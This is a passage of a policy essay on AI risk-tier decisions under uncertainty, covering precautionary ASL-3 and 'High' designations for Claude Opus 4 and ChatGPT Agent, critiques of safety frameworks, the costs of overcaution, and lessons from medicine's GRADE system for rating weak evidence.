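Choosing between the mean and the upper end of the uncertainty interval would have mattered for Claude Opus 4.5. It improved people's scores on laboratory protocols by a mean of 1.97-fold, just below the twofold improvement that Anthropic used as a signal. The upper end would also be below two only if it were less than 0.03 above the mean, which is very unlikely in a small trial. If it were 0.4 above the mean, Anthropic would need roughly 180 times as many participants to reduce that gap to 0.03.

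Raman and colleagues advise developers to collect a larger sample when the interval overlaps the threshold. That is sensible when the interval is wide because the trial was small, but a larger sample cannot correct an unrealistic test. Developers that use the mean have little reason to collect more data, while those that use the upper end of the interval can earn a lower tier by doing so.

Raman and colleagues also propose a rule under which regulators could ban a model from uses such as healthcare or lending when estimates of its risk there are highly uncertain, even if the risk has not reached a critical level. This limits the drawbacks of caution, because the model stays available for other work.

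### When developers could not rule a threshold out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections that it called ASL-3. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed the protections but "could not rule out the need" for them.

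Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also found Claude Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it was not near the threshold. The company had also started preparing the protections before it knew whether it would need them, which made caution easier when it had to decide.

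This evidence mostly shows how much Claude Opus 4 had improved over an earlier model. It is a good reason for concern, but it does not show how close the model was to the threshold. The label did not show this either, because a model that had definitely crossed the threshold would have received the same ASL-3 protections. Anterola and colleagues later described the threshold as "declared crossed" and added that this was provisional and precautionary, but someone who saw only "declared crossed" would wrongly think the crossing had been confirmed.

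OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The company treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing some requests and flagging others for expert review. A month later, OpenAI described the evidence about GPT-5's reasoning model in almost the same words.

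The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the ChatGPT Agent decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. The praise seems deserved, but evidence described as "not definitive" could be nearly conclusive or almost nonexistent. ChatGPT Agent also scored about as well as OpenAI's earlier models on tests of dangerous abilities, so its new tier does not imply a jump in ability.

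By April 2026, Anthropic was responding to doubt about the evidence with more caution at its lower weapons threshold, but to doubt about the definition with less caution at its upper one. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower threshold, but kept the protections anyway. It accepted that Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help under a very literal reading of the upper threshold. But it said this reading did not match the risks it was worried about, concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. The current policy is worded differently. Anthropic may have been right both times, since the upper threshold was badly written.

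### Stopping when nobody knows the risk

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that precautions like these fall far short. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed five companies' frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. The companies have since replaced several of them.

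One complaint from Collman and colleagues is that the frameworks treat what a developer has measured as what is true. For example, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as being for models that "pose risks of severe harm", but it could apply them only to models it had assessed as posing such risks. If the tests missed a model's dangerous abilities, that model would get no extra safeguards. Collman and colleagues also note that OpenAI had a procedure for overruling a false alarm but no way to detect a missed danger.

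They also object that companies leave out risks they do not understand. Anthropic had recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Meta considered only catastrophes for which it could identify a causal pathway and simulate a scenario. In these cases uncertainty led to fewer safeguards, whereas with Claude Opus 4 it led to more. This is their strongest point, and a framework can easily have both problems, with strict rules for doubts about listed risks and no rules for other risks.

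Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate the total risk it is creating, including risks it has not anticipated, and to stop development if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. This is slightly less strict than treating ignorance itself as a reason to stop. Even a guess would do, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by some unanticipated route, because a 20% chance calls for very different action from a 0.2% chance. They expect honest estimates to be high enough to stop the most advanced work.

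The decision would then depend on a number that evidence can hardly constrain. One developer could guess 0.2% and continue while a critic guesses 20% and demands a halt, and no test would show which guess is closer. Maxmin would not help either, because it favours stopping almost regardless of the benefits if the set of distributions includes one in which catastrophe is nearly certain. Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute the numbers and think this is largely the point, since critics can at least challenge a published guess. They are right that critics can do this, but publishing the guesses would do more to expose the disagreement than to resolve it.

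### The cost of too much caution

If "cannot rule out" means any chance above zero, every capable model will qualify for the tier. A model would have to fail a simulated attack 368 times in a row just to bring the upper end of the exact 95% interval for its success rate below 1%. Collman and colleagues ask whether Google DeepMind has a specific confidence level in mind when it uses the phrase, and every developer should have to answer that question.

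The right level depends on what the safeguards cost. If they would prevent the harm, they are worthwhile when

probability of harm > cost of the safeguards ÷ size of the harm

Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and each would do $1 billion of damage. A cautious rule flags all five but also flags 40 harmless models, so 11% of the flagged models are dangerous. If safeguards such as filters cost $10 million per model, applying them to every flagged model costs $450 million and prevents $5 billion of harm. Cancelling every flagged launch, at $300 million each, would cost $13.5 billion, which is more than the harm it would prevent. The same evidence can therefore justify requiring safeguards without justifying cancellation.

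Even filters have drawbacks. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its new protections would sometimes block legitimate questions and would need extra computing power. Caputo and colleagues would like tiers to reflect the benefits society loses when a developer holds a system back. But they find these benefits even harder to measure than the risks, because the benefits are so widely spread, and they would leave them out until measurement improves. That is understandable, but tiers will then tend to be too strict for systems with large benefits that nobody can measure.

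Cautious ratings can also put so many systems in the top tier that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026 and has since given GPT-5.5 Instant the same rating in both cybersecurity and biology. It is the first Instant model to be rated High in either area. Something similar may happen in Europe. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, but they warned in a statement alongside the European Commission's text that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

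A tier may fill up because many models have become dangerous, so a full tier does not prove that anyone was too cautious. But a regulator with a small staff then needs another way to decide which models to inspect first. It could add a tier at the top, or label which models are there because of strong evidence and which are there as a precaution. Labeling takes less work and also shows where more testing could move a model down.

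### What medicine does with weak evidence

GRADE, the medical evidence-rating system that some IPCC authors have adapted, separates the quality of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. A panel rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, then makes a strong or conditional recommendation. A strong recommendation means that almost all well-informed patients would want the treatment, while a conditional one means that many would reasonably refuse it. The choice depends on the panel's certainty, the size of the benefits and harms, the cost, and how much patients differ in what they value.

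Low certainty normally leads to a conditional recommendation. GRADE's guidance allows a strong one in five situations, which have rough equivalents in AI:

| Situation | Medical example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Life is in danger and the treatment may help | Give plasma or vitamin K to a patient on blood thinners who is bleeding in the brain | Cut off a model's internet access during a suspected attack |
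| The benefit is doubtful, but the harm or cost is certain | Do not use whole-body scans to screen for cancer | Do not require a filter that blocks many medical researchers and may stop no attackers |
| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Try antibiotics before surgery for some early stomach lymphomas | Use the less intrusive of two safeguards that seem to work equally well |
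| Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be more dangerous | Avoid certain blood-pressure drugs in pregnancy | Offer access through the developer's servers if users would gain nothing from downloading the weights |
| The treatment might do catastrophic harm | Do not give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | Do not publish the weights of a model that may help someone start a pandemic |

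Some of the exceptions favour not intervening. Doubtful benefits and certain costs justify a strong recommendation against a treatment, and the same reasoning would count against requiring AI developers to adopt expensive safeguards that nobody has shown to work.

Panels do not always limit strong recommendations on weak evidence to rare cases. Paul Alexander and colleagues examined World Health Organization guidelines from 2007 to 2012 and found that more than half of the strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of these may have qualified as exceptions. But experts evidently find it hard to call their advice conditional when they are convinced of it, and AI developers and their critics would probably find it no easier.

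An AI framework could likewise state separately, for each decision, how certain the evidence is and how firmly the safeguards apply. To make this separation harder to abuse, it could require anyone who imposes strict safeguards on weak evidence to name the exception that justifies them. Claude Opus 4's label might then have been "ASL-3 protections required; low certainty that the model crosses the threshold; possible catastrophic harm". The vetted release in the cyber case fits none of the exceptions well, so its tier would be conditional on the vetting audit.

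The catastrophe exception needs a limit, since people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any advanced model. A regulator could require anyone who invokes the exception to describe how the catastrophe would happen, as the IPCC described the collapse of ice cliffs when it would not rule out two metres of sea-level rise. The exception would then not cover dangers that nobody can yet describe. To guard against those too, the regulator could require basic safeguards for every frontier model, whatever its tier.

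Precautionary tiers also need a review date. Medical panels can revise a recommendation when new trials come in, but AI developers often replace a model before anyone has settled what it could do. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the protections from Claude Opus 4 if further tests showed the model did not need them. Eleven months and several models later, it still found the question hard to answer. With a review date, Anthropic could have been required to report which tests it had tried, why they had not settled the question, and what it would try next, although the review itself would not have produced the answer.
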